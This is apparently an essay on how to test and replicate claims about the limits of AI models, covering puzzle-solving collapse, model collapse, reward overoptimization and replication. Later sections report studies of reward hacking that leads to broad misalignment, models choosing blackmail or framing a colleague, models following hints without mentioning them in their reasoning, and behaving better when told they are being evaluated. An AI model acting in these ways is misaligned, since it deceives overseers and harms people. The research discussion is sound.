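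The team also needs enough attempts at each size. By the formula for zero successes in n trials, 10 failures in a row rule out only success rates above 26%, and 25 rule out only rates above 11%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

### How pass-or-fail scoring creates a cliff

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 500 steps only about 0.7% of the time.

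The Tower of Hanoi makes this fall look even more sudden. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution and roughly squares the probability of getting it all right.

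| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this model's performance appears to collapse between five and nine disks, although its accuracy per move never changes. The table therefore shows an abrupt fall in a model that follows the algorithm equally well at every size. This contradicts the view of Utsho and colleagues, who expect a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually and treat an abrupt fall as a sign that it relies on surface patterns.

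Pass-or-fail scoring is still the right choice for someone who needs all 500 steps to be correct. It supports the claim that the model rarely completes such a task, but it doesn't show that some ability fails partway through.

Real errors often depend on one another, so the formula is only a rough guide. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures on three tests of AI agents resembled cases in which earlier mistakes led to more mistakes.

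The same scoring effect can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted many such jumps with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. But some jumps remain even with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions by the probability they gave to the right answer, and performance still began to improve only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. A team therefore has to try a continuous metric on its own data before it can say whether a sudden collapse is real.

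### The puzzle dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two groups of pieces swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be near another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The team took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a program.

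Accuracy eventually fell to near zero on all four puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The paper suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

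Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the models had received zeros on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also attributed the collapse on Tower of Hanoi to limits on answer length. In an early draft, Lawsen calculated that 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, but this assumed that the models wrote out the list of moves again at every step. The corrected calculation assumes that they write the list once, at ten tokens per move, and puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well above the collapse. Lawsen then argued that models cut their answers short before the limit, and cited one output that did so explicitly. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though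 there were too few trials for a firm figure.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They replied that with ten disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023, long before the models could run out of space. The models had also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

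They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. Performance still collapsed, so they concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. This test is weaker than it looks, because a model without randomness can still get one move in a hundred wrong, and those errors can still build up. Every eight-disk puzzle also starts from the same position, so repeated runs should give nearly the same answer, and the score will be close to either 0% or 100%. In Blocks World, setting the temperature to zero moved the point of collapse from 30 blocks to 4.

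In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is evidence against answer length as the main cause.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat when the team used only solvable puzzles. The hardest puzzles had just four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which leaves very few valid solutions. Gemini also did well with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so it did not show the early failure they reported.

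Two models still failed when a program kept track of the disks for them, so losing track of the disks may not fully explain the failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models move one disk at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. With only one run per size, the exact point of failure is uncertain.

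Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated task length from puzzle size by always using ten disks and varying how many moves they asked for, usually with 200 samples per length. They gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew. The curve fitted a formula in which small errors in attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant text, build up until they cross a threshold. A simpler formula that treats errors as independent fitted poorly. The good fit shows that accuracy can collapse without any sudden breakdown in reasoning, though it doesn't prove that errors arise this way.

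Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general limit in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They made fresh calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, for every move. Each call included the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake in 1,048,575 moves. In separate tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the team added disks.

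Their formula shows why voting helps so much. If a model is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system has a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. But if p is below 0.5, voting makes errors more likely. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time, the correct move wins by three votes only 23% of the time.

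Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that in large Checker Jumping puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were reliable on nearly every move but got a few wrong more than half the time. When o4-mini was asked for one move at a time, it failed beyond 11 pieces per side, even with voting on each move. When the system also had the model work out several moves ahead, it could solve puzzles with 13 pieces per side. The hard moves differed between models, so the difficulty probably comes more from the models than from the puzzle.

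These results support the narrow boundary claim that several reasoning models from 2025, working without tools or voting, could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi beyond about eight disks. They do not establish a limit on reasoning in general, because a weaker model carried out a far longer solution under a different procedure. Meyerson and colleagues gave that model the strategy, though, so their result shows reliable execution but is little evidence of whether the model could have found the strategy itself.

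### Training on generated data

"Model collapse" is a different phenomenon, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and brought it to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained each generation of a model on data from the previous one, and quality fell. Because the internet now contains a lot of AI-generated text, many people took this as a forecast for AI in general.

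A simple example shows how much the forecast depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose the model is an estimate of people's average height. The first generation's estimate averages the heights of T real people and has an expected squared error of v. The second generation's estimate averages T artificial heights drawn from a distribution centred on the first estimate. This adds a new random error of the same size to the first one, so the expected squared error is 2v, and after n generations it is nv.

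If each generation keeps all the earlier data, real and artificial, the new heights make up 1/n of the data in generation n. Their random error therefore shifts the average by only 1/n as much and adds v/n² to the squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their sum has a limit.

| Data used by generation n | Expected squared error | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
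| T new samples from the latest model | nv | 100v | Grows without limit |
| nT new samples from the latest model | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)v | 5.2v | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| All earlier data plus T new samples | (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²)v | 1.63v | Approaches 1.64v |

The second and third rows use the same amount of data, so the difference between them comes entirely from keeping the old samples.

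Researchers have proved similar results for linear regression. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) derived the steady growth in the first row, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that keeping all the data limits the error. In the example, the limit is v times π²/6, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened the first result by proving that when new data replace the old, the error grows without limit with probability one, not just on average.

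Generated data can still cause errors when the real data is kept. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studied a single round of training on a mix of real data and generated data with a fixed flaw. In the height example, if a share p of the data is generated and is too high by c on average, the estimate will be too high by pc however much data the team collects, and the squared error can't fall below p²c². With 10% generated data, that minimum is 0.01c².

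This result is compatible with the one about keeping all the data because the two papers use "collapse" differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it for error that grows without limit over many generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for error that stops falling as the dataset grows. A team claiming that generated data causes collapse, or that it doesn't, has to say which meaning it intends, whether old data stay in the training set, and how good the generated data are. The proofs also concern models much simpler than language models, so they are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how much a language model's performance will decline.

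### Reward overoptimization

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The predictions are imperfect, so after enough training the language model may earn high scores with answers that people would dislike. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for people's true preferences.

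The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from those of the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two give every answer with the same probability. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, relative to its starting level, follows

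R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10.

This decline is gradual. The model keeps 84% of its peak gain at d = 7 and half at about d = 8.5. Whether that counts as a collapse depends on how large a drop the team preregistered.

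A team could also miss the decline by stopping too early. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. With n = 1,000 answers, d is about 2.4, and the reward in this example is still rising. Reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. The values of α and β are illustrative, so the peak may fall elsewhere in practice. A team that reports no overoptimization should therefore state how far it optimized.

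For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β log d). Under this formula, the reward rises to a peak, then falls back to its starting level at e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. Penalizing movement away from the starting model, a common precaution, did not measurably increase the true reward at a given distance.

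Later work tested whether the separate reward model causes overoptimization by studying direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these algorithms overoptimize too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency towards longer answers did not solve the problem.

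*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. It found that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, increasing K brings no further gain. Doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons. This curve levels off, whereas the 2022 formula turns down, so a claim that the true reward eventually falls must be supported by measurements of the fall.

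Two of the three studies used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and the third used GPT-4. Heavy optimization can produce strange answers that the judge model also scores inaccurately, so a team should have people check a sample of answers from both sides of the peak.

### Checks before calling it a collapse

Before testing a model on a puzzle, a team should solve every instance with an ordinary search program and keep the solutions. This would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The team should then count the tokens in each solution and set the output limit high enough to fit the full answer and ample reasoning. As a positive control, it should run the solutions through its own parser and grader, in each format the models tend to use.

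The team should record how each failed attempt ended, for example with an illegal move, an answer cut short or text the parser couldn't read. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format. Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted answers are more likely to be wrong, so excluding them can hide part of a fall in performance. A team that excludes them should publish how many it dropped at each problem size.

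For the Tower of Hanoi, one graded metric is the number of correct moves before the first mistake. If the error rate per move is constant, this number should level off as the puzzle gets longer. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which suggests that its error rate rose. But with an error rate of 1%, the position of the first mistake has a standard deviation of about 100 moves. An average over 25 attempts would have a standard error of about 20, so a gap of 50 moves between two such averages is weak evidence. Testing single moves from many correct positions would measure the error rate more precisely.

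Finally, the team should remove the suspected cause, change nothing else and run the test again. Lawsen's request for a program removed the need for a long answer, but it also changed the task from carrying out 32,767 moves to writing a few lines of code. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept the original task and shortened each answer, so their result is better evidence about whether length caused the failure. The team should repeat this test on each puzzle in its claim, because a fix that works on one may not work on another. Voting on single moves was enough for a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed on Checker Jumping puzzles of fewer than 200 moves.

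## Replication by other teams and on newer models

A team that repeats its own experiment also repeats its oversights. For example, it was an outsider who noticed that some of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* were impossible to solve. A boundary claim therefore needs testing by people who had no part in the original work, and later on newer models.

### What each kind of replication can find

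A second team can rerun the original code, rebuild the experiment from the published description, or test the claim on new models or data.

| Method | Errors it can expose | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Missing files, unrecorded settings, results picked by hand | Bugs in the code, a faulty grader |
| Rebuild from the paper | Bugs, and choices the paper left out | Flaws in the published design |
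| Test new models or data | Results peculiar to one model family or dataset | A biased measurement that every team uses |

Rerunning published code is the easiest check, and it usually gives the same figures. In *Where are the AI safety replications*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one researcher describes going further and rewriting the code of earlier interpretability studies. Rewriting makes bugs and poor design choices much easier to notice, and the researcher suspects that many AI safety papers contain important ones that nobody has found. But rewriting takes a lot of time and brings little reward.

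Someone writing a new scoring program for Chen and colleagues' maths experiment might well have distinguished 3/4 from 0.75, which the original program failed to do.

Some errors are in an experiment's design, and running more seeds repeats them. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examines the claim that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. For the programming task, the original team had based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem. More seeds with that reward couldn't have shown whether other kinds of feedback have the same effect. The second team tried to reproduce one of the original settings and failed.

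A replication can also confirm a result but undermine its explanation. Anthropic researchers had reported that a model can sometimes detect changes they make to its internal activity, suggesting a form of introspection. In *Introspection or confusion?*, a newcomer to the field reproduced the effect in small open models but traced it to noise that the changes introduced. A team that compared only the detection rates would have counted this as a successful replication. The noise explanation may not hold for larger models.

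### Why studies that agree can all be wrong

Independent teams can agree closely and all be wrong if they search for results in the same way. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, proves this for a simple case in which each study calculates many estimates of the same quantity, all right on average, and reports the largest. In Biau's example, the true value is 0 and each study chooses from 2,981 estimates, each with a standard deviation of 0.100. The reported values average 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033 across studies.

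The reported value varies so little because, among thousands of estimates, there is almost always one that is at least three standard deviations too high and hardly ever one that is five too high. Two studies that each searched this many estimates will typically differ by about 0.05, even though both are badly wrong, whereas two that each fixed a single analysis in advance would differ by about 0.14. The studies that searched also have only a 1 in 2,981 chance of having picked the same analysis, so a reader comparing their methods would see two different analyses with nearly the same result.

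The calculation also works in reverse. If the true effect were 0.354 and every team reported its smallest estimate, they would all report an effect close to zero, and their agreement would make the boundary look well replicated.

This example assumes that the estimates are independent, but different analyses of one dataset usually overlap. Biau also covers overlapping analyses and shows that the bias depends on how much their results can differ, so thousands of near-copies of one analysis would add little bias. Choosing the analysis on one sample and evaluating it on a fresh one fixes the problem. Including a team that hopes to find the effect also helps, because any bias in its search will probably be in the opposite direction.

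Teams also have to decide what counts as agreement. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) describes a social science project that applied thirteen measures of success to one set of replications, with success rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%. The paper also reports that in cancer biology 80% of 15 null effects replicated, compared with 40% of 97 positive ones. The rate for null effects is high partly because of the weak tests that Pawel and colleagues found among them. Someone replicating a boundary claim should repeat the original equivalence test or upper bound, with the same margin or threshold.

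Alongi and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with the probability that the effect underlying all the studies exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Their model separates chance variation from real differences between studies. It can't remove a bias that all the studies share, because that bias becomes part of the estimated effect.

### Second Look Research

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* states that nobody had tried to check empirical AI safety papers systematically before 2026. It sets out the plan for a group now called Second Look Research, which started with a summer fellowship.

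Its founder warns against hunting for bad papers, because a team with that mandate will always find some. If a team's replications keep confirming its opinions, the results probably reflect those opinions more than the papers. The founder expects most replications to find that everything works, apart from a minor issue or two.

The group rebuilds each experiment from scratch, exactly as the paper describes it, and compares the results. It then looks for weaknesses such as a badly built baseline, or a limitation visible in the code but missing from the paper. When the results differ, it asks the original researchers for help, since the mistake may be its own. If it still can't explain the difference, it reports what it tried and says the implications are unclear. Researchers who disagree with a replication can have their comment attached to it.

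Five criteria guide the choice of papers to replicate: influence on public discussion, policy or company practice; how much other research depends on the paper; how likely it seems to fail; the time and money needed to replicate it; and how recent it is. Because the third criterion favours doubtful papers, the failure rate among the chosen papers won't be a fair estimate for the whole field.

Even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing, which is one reason the founder prefers hiring people to offering bounties. Repeating a finished replication on a new model takes much less work, and the group expects it to usually cost about $5,000 or less, and sometimes nothing.

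An early published replication tested a boundary claim by Emmons and colleagues, who had added hints towards a wrong answer to science questions for Google's Gemini models. The models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. When they had to do a calculation to decode the hint, they rarely followed it, and when they did, they wrote the calculation out. If this holds generally, people who monitor a model's written reasoning will miss less on hard tasks than on easy ones.

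Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found the same pattern in 11 models from 6 families, though the size of the effect varied a lot. For simple hints, the rate of hidden hint-following exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points in some models and by 38 in GPT-5.5. Dhoot added a filter that kept only questions the model could answer at least half the time, which roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints. Without the filter, the rate was close to the original figure, so Dhoot could attribute the drop to the filter rather than to a mistake in the rebuilt experiment.

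Another of the group's replications, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, extended a finding about whether models can control their internal activity when asked to think, or not to think, about something. It included several Qwen3 models.

One reader who objected to the founder's plan asked for an example of a safety paper whose early replication would have saved other researchers more effort than the replication took. The founder named a Redwood Research project on adversarial training, whose researchers had admitted that parts of their own write-up were misleading. This example is weak because the correction came without a replication group. The founder also replied that confirming a result is useful because researchers can't currently assume that published work will replicate.

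Another reader suggested that AI companies already replicate any technique they plan to use. The founder doubts this and points out that such work would be private anyway. The objection is weakest for boundary claims, because a company has little reason to retest a technique that a paper has reported as useless. A third reader thought important findings attract scrutiny on their own. The founder replied that it is better to find a mistake before other research depends on it.

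### Emergent misalignment and its failed replications

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on unrelated questions the team had selected and about 6% of the time on a larger preregistered set. The effect was weaker in open models.

*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes an attempt with one of those open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the original data. The grader marked 18% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with 3% before fine-tuning. But 57% of the fine-tuned model's answers were computer code, which the grader often counted as misaligned because it was insecure. When asked how to make a quick buck, for example, the model wrote a web application. A version trained on secure code wrote code almost as often, and the grader marked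 12% of its answers as misaligned. Excluding the code answers removed most of the gap between the two fine-tuned versions, and the replicator concluded that the replication had failed.

The replicator suggests two main causes for the failure. One is LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. This is doubtful, because the replicator reports copying the training settings, including those for LoRA, from the original paper. The other is that the attempt stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits, whereas the original used 16. This is plausible but untested. The replicator never produced the effect at 16 bits with the same code, so the attempt had no positive control and a bug could also explain the failure. The attempt is too little evidence for the post's conclusion that the effect is fragile.

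Successful replications can also go unnoticed. A participant in *Where are the AI safety replications* reproduced the effect when the paper came out and found that it persisted without any of the examples containing one insecure command. The participant mentioned this only in a Twitter comment, so a reader counting published attempts would have missed it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported another route to emergent misalignment in 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, for instance by ending a program before the tests could fail, also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not rerun the experiment because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, in *(Some)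 Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

The cheating replicated well, but the misalignment that followed was much less consistent. When the prompt described the possible cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models had instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models cheated but neither GPT-OSS model did.

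| Source | Model and training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | GPT-4o, insecure code | About 20% on selected questions, 6% on preregistered ones |
| 4-bit replication | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 18%, against 12% after secure code |
| UK institute | Olmo 32B, insecure code | About 4 points more than before |
| UK institute | Olmo 32B, cheats described in the prompt | 6.4% |
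| UK institute | GPT-OSS 20B, cheats described in the prompt | 4.1% |
| UK institute | Olmo 32B, cheats described in documents | 6.3% and 5.7% with two seeds |
| UK institute | Olmo 7B, cheats described in documents | 12.8% and 10.0% with two seeds |

These rates are hard to compare because the tests and graders differ. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's graders, which had counted gibberish and answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and dropped two of the six tests. But their overall rates equal the sum of the remaining four scores divided by six, which counts the dropped tests as zero. Dividing by four would raise the figures for Olmo 7B to 19.3% and 15.0%. Most of the misalignment came from one test, which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Olmo 7B did so 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other. Its rates on the other three tests were between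 2.5% and 10%.

The high rates for Olmo 7B are also less convincing than they look, because the model drifted slightly towards misalignment even when given the same training in an environment where cheating was impossible. Olmo 32B had lower rates, but its increase over this kind of baseline was statistically significant.

Betley and colleagues claimed that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. A failed replication in one setup doesn't refute this, though several failures would count against the stronger claim that such training usually has this effect. A failure alone also doesn't establish the boundary claim that a certain recipe is safe for a certain model. To support that claim, a team would first reproduce the effect with its own code, then change one part of the recipe at a time until the effect disappeared, and repeat the runs with and without the last change over enough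 seeds.

The institute took a useful step in this direction by testing insecure code on Olmo 32B. A recipe close to the original produced only a weak effect, so the model's weak response to cheating is poor evidence that cheating in particular is harmless. Golechha and colleagues suggest possible reasons their result differs from Anthropic's. Their models may have been too small, or may have memorized the three available cheats without learning anything more general. Anthropic's model may also have associated cheating with bad character more strongly, or had a firmer sense of its own identity. A team could test each of these explanations separately.

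### Training on documents about AI behaviour

OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI replicated part of what Tice and colleagues found. On the multiple-choice questions that both teams used, models trained on the good examples chose the aligned answer more often than models trained on the bad ones. Tice and colleagues reported rates of about 75% and 60%, while OpenAI found smaller gaps and much higher scores for all its versions. The disagreement is about whether the effect extends to chat and agent tasks after the kind of training that commercial models receive.

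Tice and colleagues added documents during both pretraining and midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, while OpenAI added them only in midtraining. OpenAI then trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, which the earlier study had not done. It left out safety training to avoid obscuring the effect of the documents.

On the chat tests, both versions trained on extra documents scored at least as well as the one trained without them. The version with bad examples did better than the one with good examples on a test of concern for human well-being, and worse on a blackmail scenario. OpenAI suggests that the documents may make alignment more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. This would explain why both kinds helped, but not why they had opposite effects on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI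 trained each version only once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations. A team would train six versions of one model, adding one of three types of document to each in either pretraining or midtraining. The documents would show good behaviour, show bad behaviour, or discuss AI safety without any AI making a choice. A seventh version would get no extra documents. All seven would get enough instruction training to attempt the tasks, then take the same tests before and after the same reasoning training. The team would use several seeds and set a margin in advance.

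If reasoning training erases the effect, the versions with good and bad examples will differ on agent tasks before that training but not after it. If the effect never extends to agent tasks, they won't differ at either point. If timing explains the result, only the versions that received the documents during pretraining will still differ at the end. If salience explains it, the neutral texts will help as much as the others. The team should also train one version directly on good behaviour in agent tasks, as a positive control. If the tests can't distinguish that version from the baseline, they can't show that the documents have no effect.

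### Tests that appear in later training data

Once a team publishes its test scenarios, the scenarios and articles about them can enter the training data of later models. A newer model may then behave well because it recognizes the test.

*From 8B to frontier* tested models in simulated scenarios where they could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so at most 1% of the time under every condition. This could reflect better general training, training aimed at these well-known scenarios, or recognition of the test. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, so publicity around such scenarios isn't enough to make a model behave well.

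Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that recognition can matter. In a version of Olmo 32B that had learned to cheat, telling the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated reduced misaligned behaviour more than instructing it to act ethically. The samples were small, and in a version that had not learned to cheat, the same kind of instruction slightly increased misbehaviour.

New scenarios test a newer model better than the original ones do. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour when they wrote new simulations of plausible deployments. The new scenarios might be harder, so a team should run an older model on both sets. If the older model misbehaves equally often in both and the newer one misbehaves mainly in the new set, the improvement on the old set probably doesn't generalize.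 A team can prepare for this comparison by sharing some of its original scenarios only with an outside evaluator.

### When a boundary claim expires

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

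The models tested in March did score under 1%, but the conclusion that frontier models could not do such tasks was wrong within eight months. The two November scores came from the same model and differed because of the setup. A limit on a fixed model can therefore also stop holding if someone finds a better way to use the model.

A limit found in one generation of models may stop holding before anyone retests it. Filler tokens are irrelevant text placed before a model's answer, and a model that benefits from them can do extra computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on four maths tasks, and of the GPT-3 family on thirteen others. Only GPT-4 showed a possible benefit, on one task. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, reported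 that these techniques substantially improved many recent models' performance at maths. He traced the ability back to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, so the limit may have been out of date for 21 months. GPT-4's possible benefit was a reason to retest sooner, because when the strongest model's result is unclear, the next model may well cross the boundary.

A team should date its claim by the last day of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that most papers leave this date out. The team should also list the strongest models available that day and say which of them it tested. If the claim is about models in general, the team should set a date to review it, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that waiting a year can be too long.

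The claim should also name the events that would reopen it:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A more capable model comes out | Treat the new model as outside the claim until someone tests it |
| Someone finds a better prompt, tool or setup | Repeat the test on the original model |
| Users or attackers can afford more attempts | Repeat the test with the larger budget |
| Someone finds a bug or leaked answers | Suspend the claim and analyse the data again |
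| Someone reports a counterexample | Check it, and withdraw the claim if it holds up |

Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, but whether a model blackmails people depends on how its developer trained it. Claims about behaviour therefore need an additional rule: any new model can reopen them, even if it is less capable than the models already tested.

A quick check can show whether a new model needs urgent attention. If the true success rate has risen to 10%, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. If it has risen only to 1%, the chance is 26%. Thirty failures therefore make a large change unlikely, but the team has to repeat the full test to renew a claim that the rate is below 1%. Each renewal also adds another chance of error. If ten new models all have a true rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes by luck.

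The team should rerun the original model alongside the new one. If the original model's results have changed, the cause may be a difference in the software, the grader or the company's service. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so the first test should include at least one model that the team can download and keep.

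## A worked case: does reinforcement learning give a language model new reasoning abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for each correct final answer. This usually raises the share of problems the model gets right on its first try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does so without adding new reasoning abilities. They described the trained models' reasoning as "bounded by the base model", meaning the model before reinforcement learning. If they are right, evaluators could estimate what this training might bring out of a model by sampling the base model many times.

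Researchers have disputed the claim for well over a year, with new experiments on both sides.

### The claim and its evidence

Yue and colleagues compared each trained model with its base by pass@k. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they sampled n answers, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among 256, for example, half of all choices of 128 include it, so pass@128 is 0.5. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

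A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them half the time and the other two never. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 40%, but its pass@128 has fallen from almost 100% to 80%.

The team reported this pattern for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and for Llama 3.1 8B, on six maths benchmarks. It found similar results for code and for problems with images. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in maths and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128, a difference of roughly 24 problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

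Some of the right answers could have been lucky guesses, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. For AIME, the team first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. They found valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 rarely solved problems that they could judge. The base model's rare successes seem mostly genuine, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

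As a positive control, the study also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The trained model scored above its base model at every k, so the test could detect an increase in the number of problems a model can solve.

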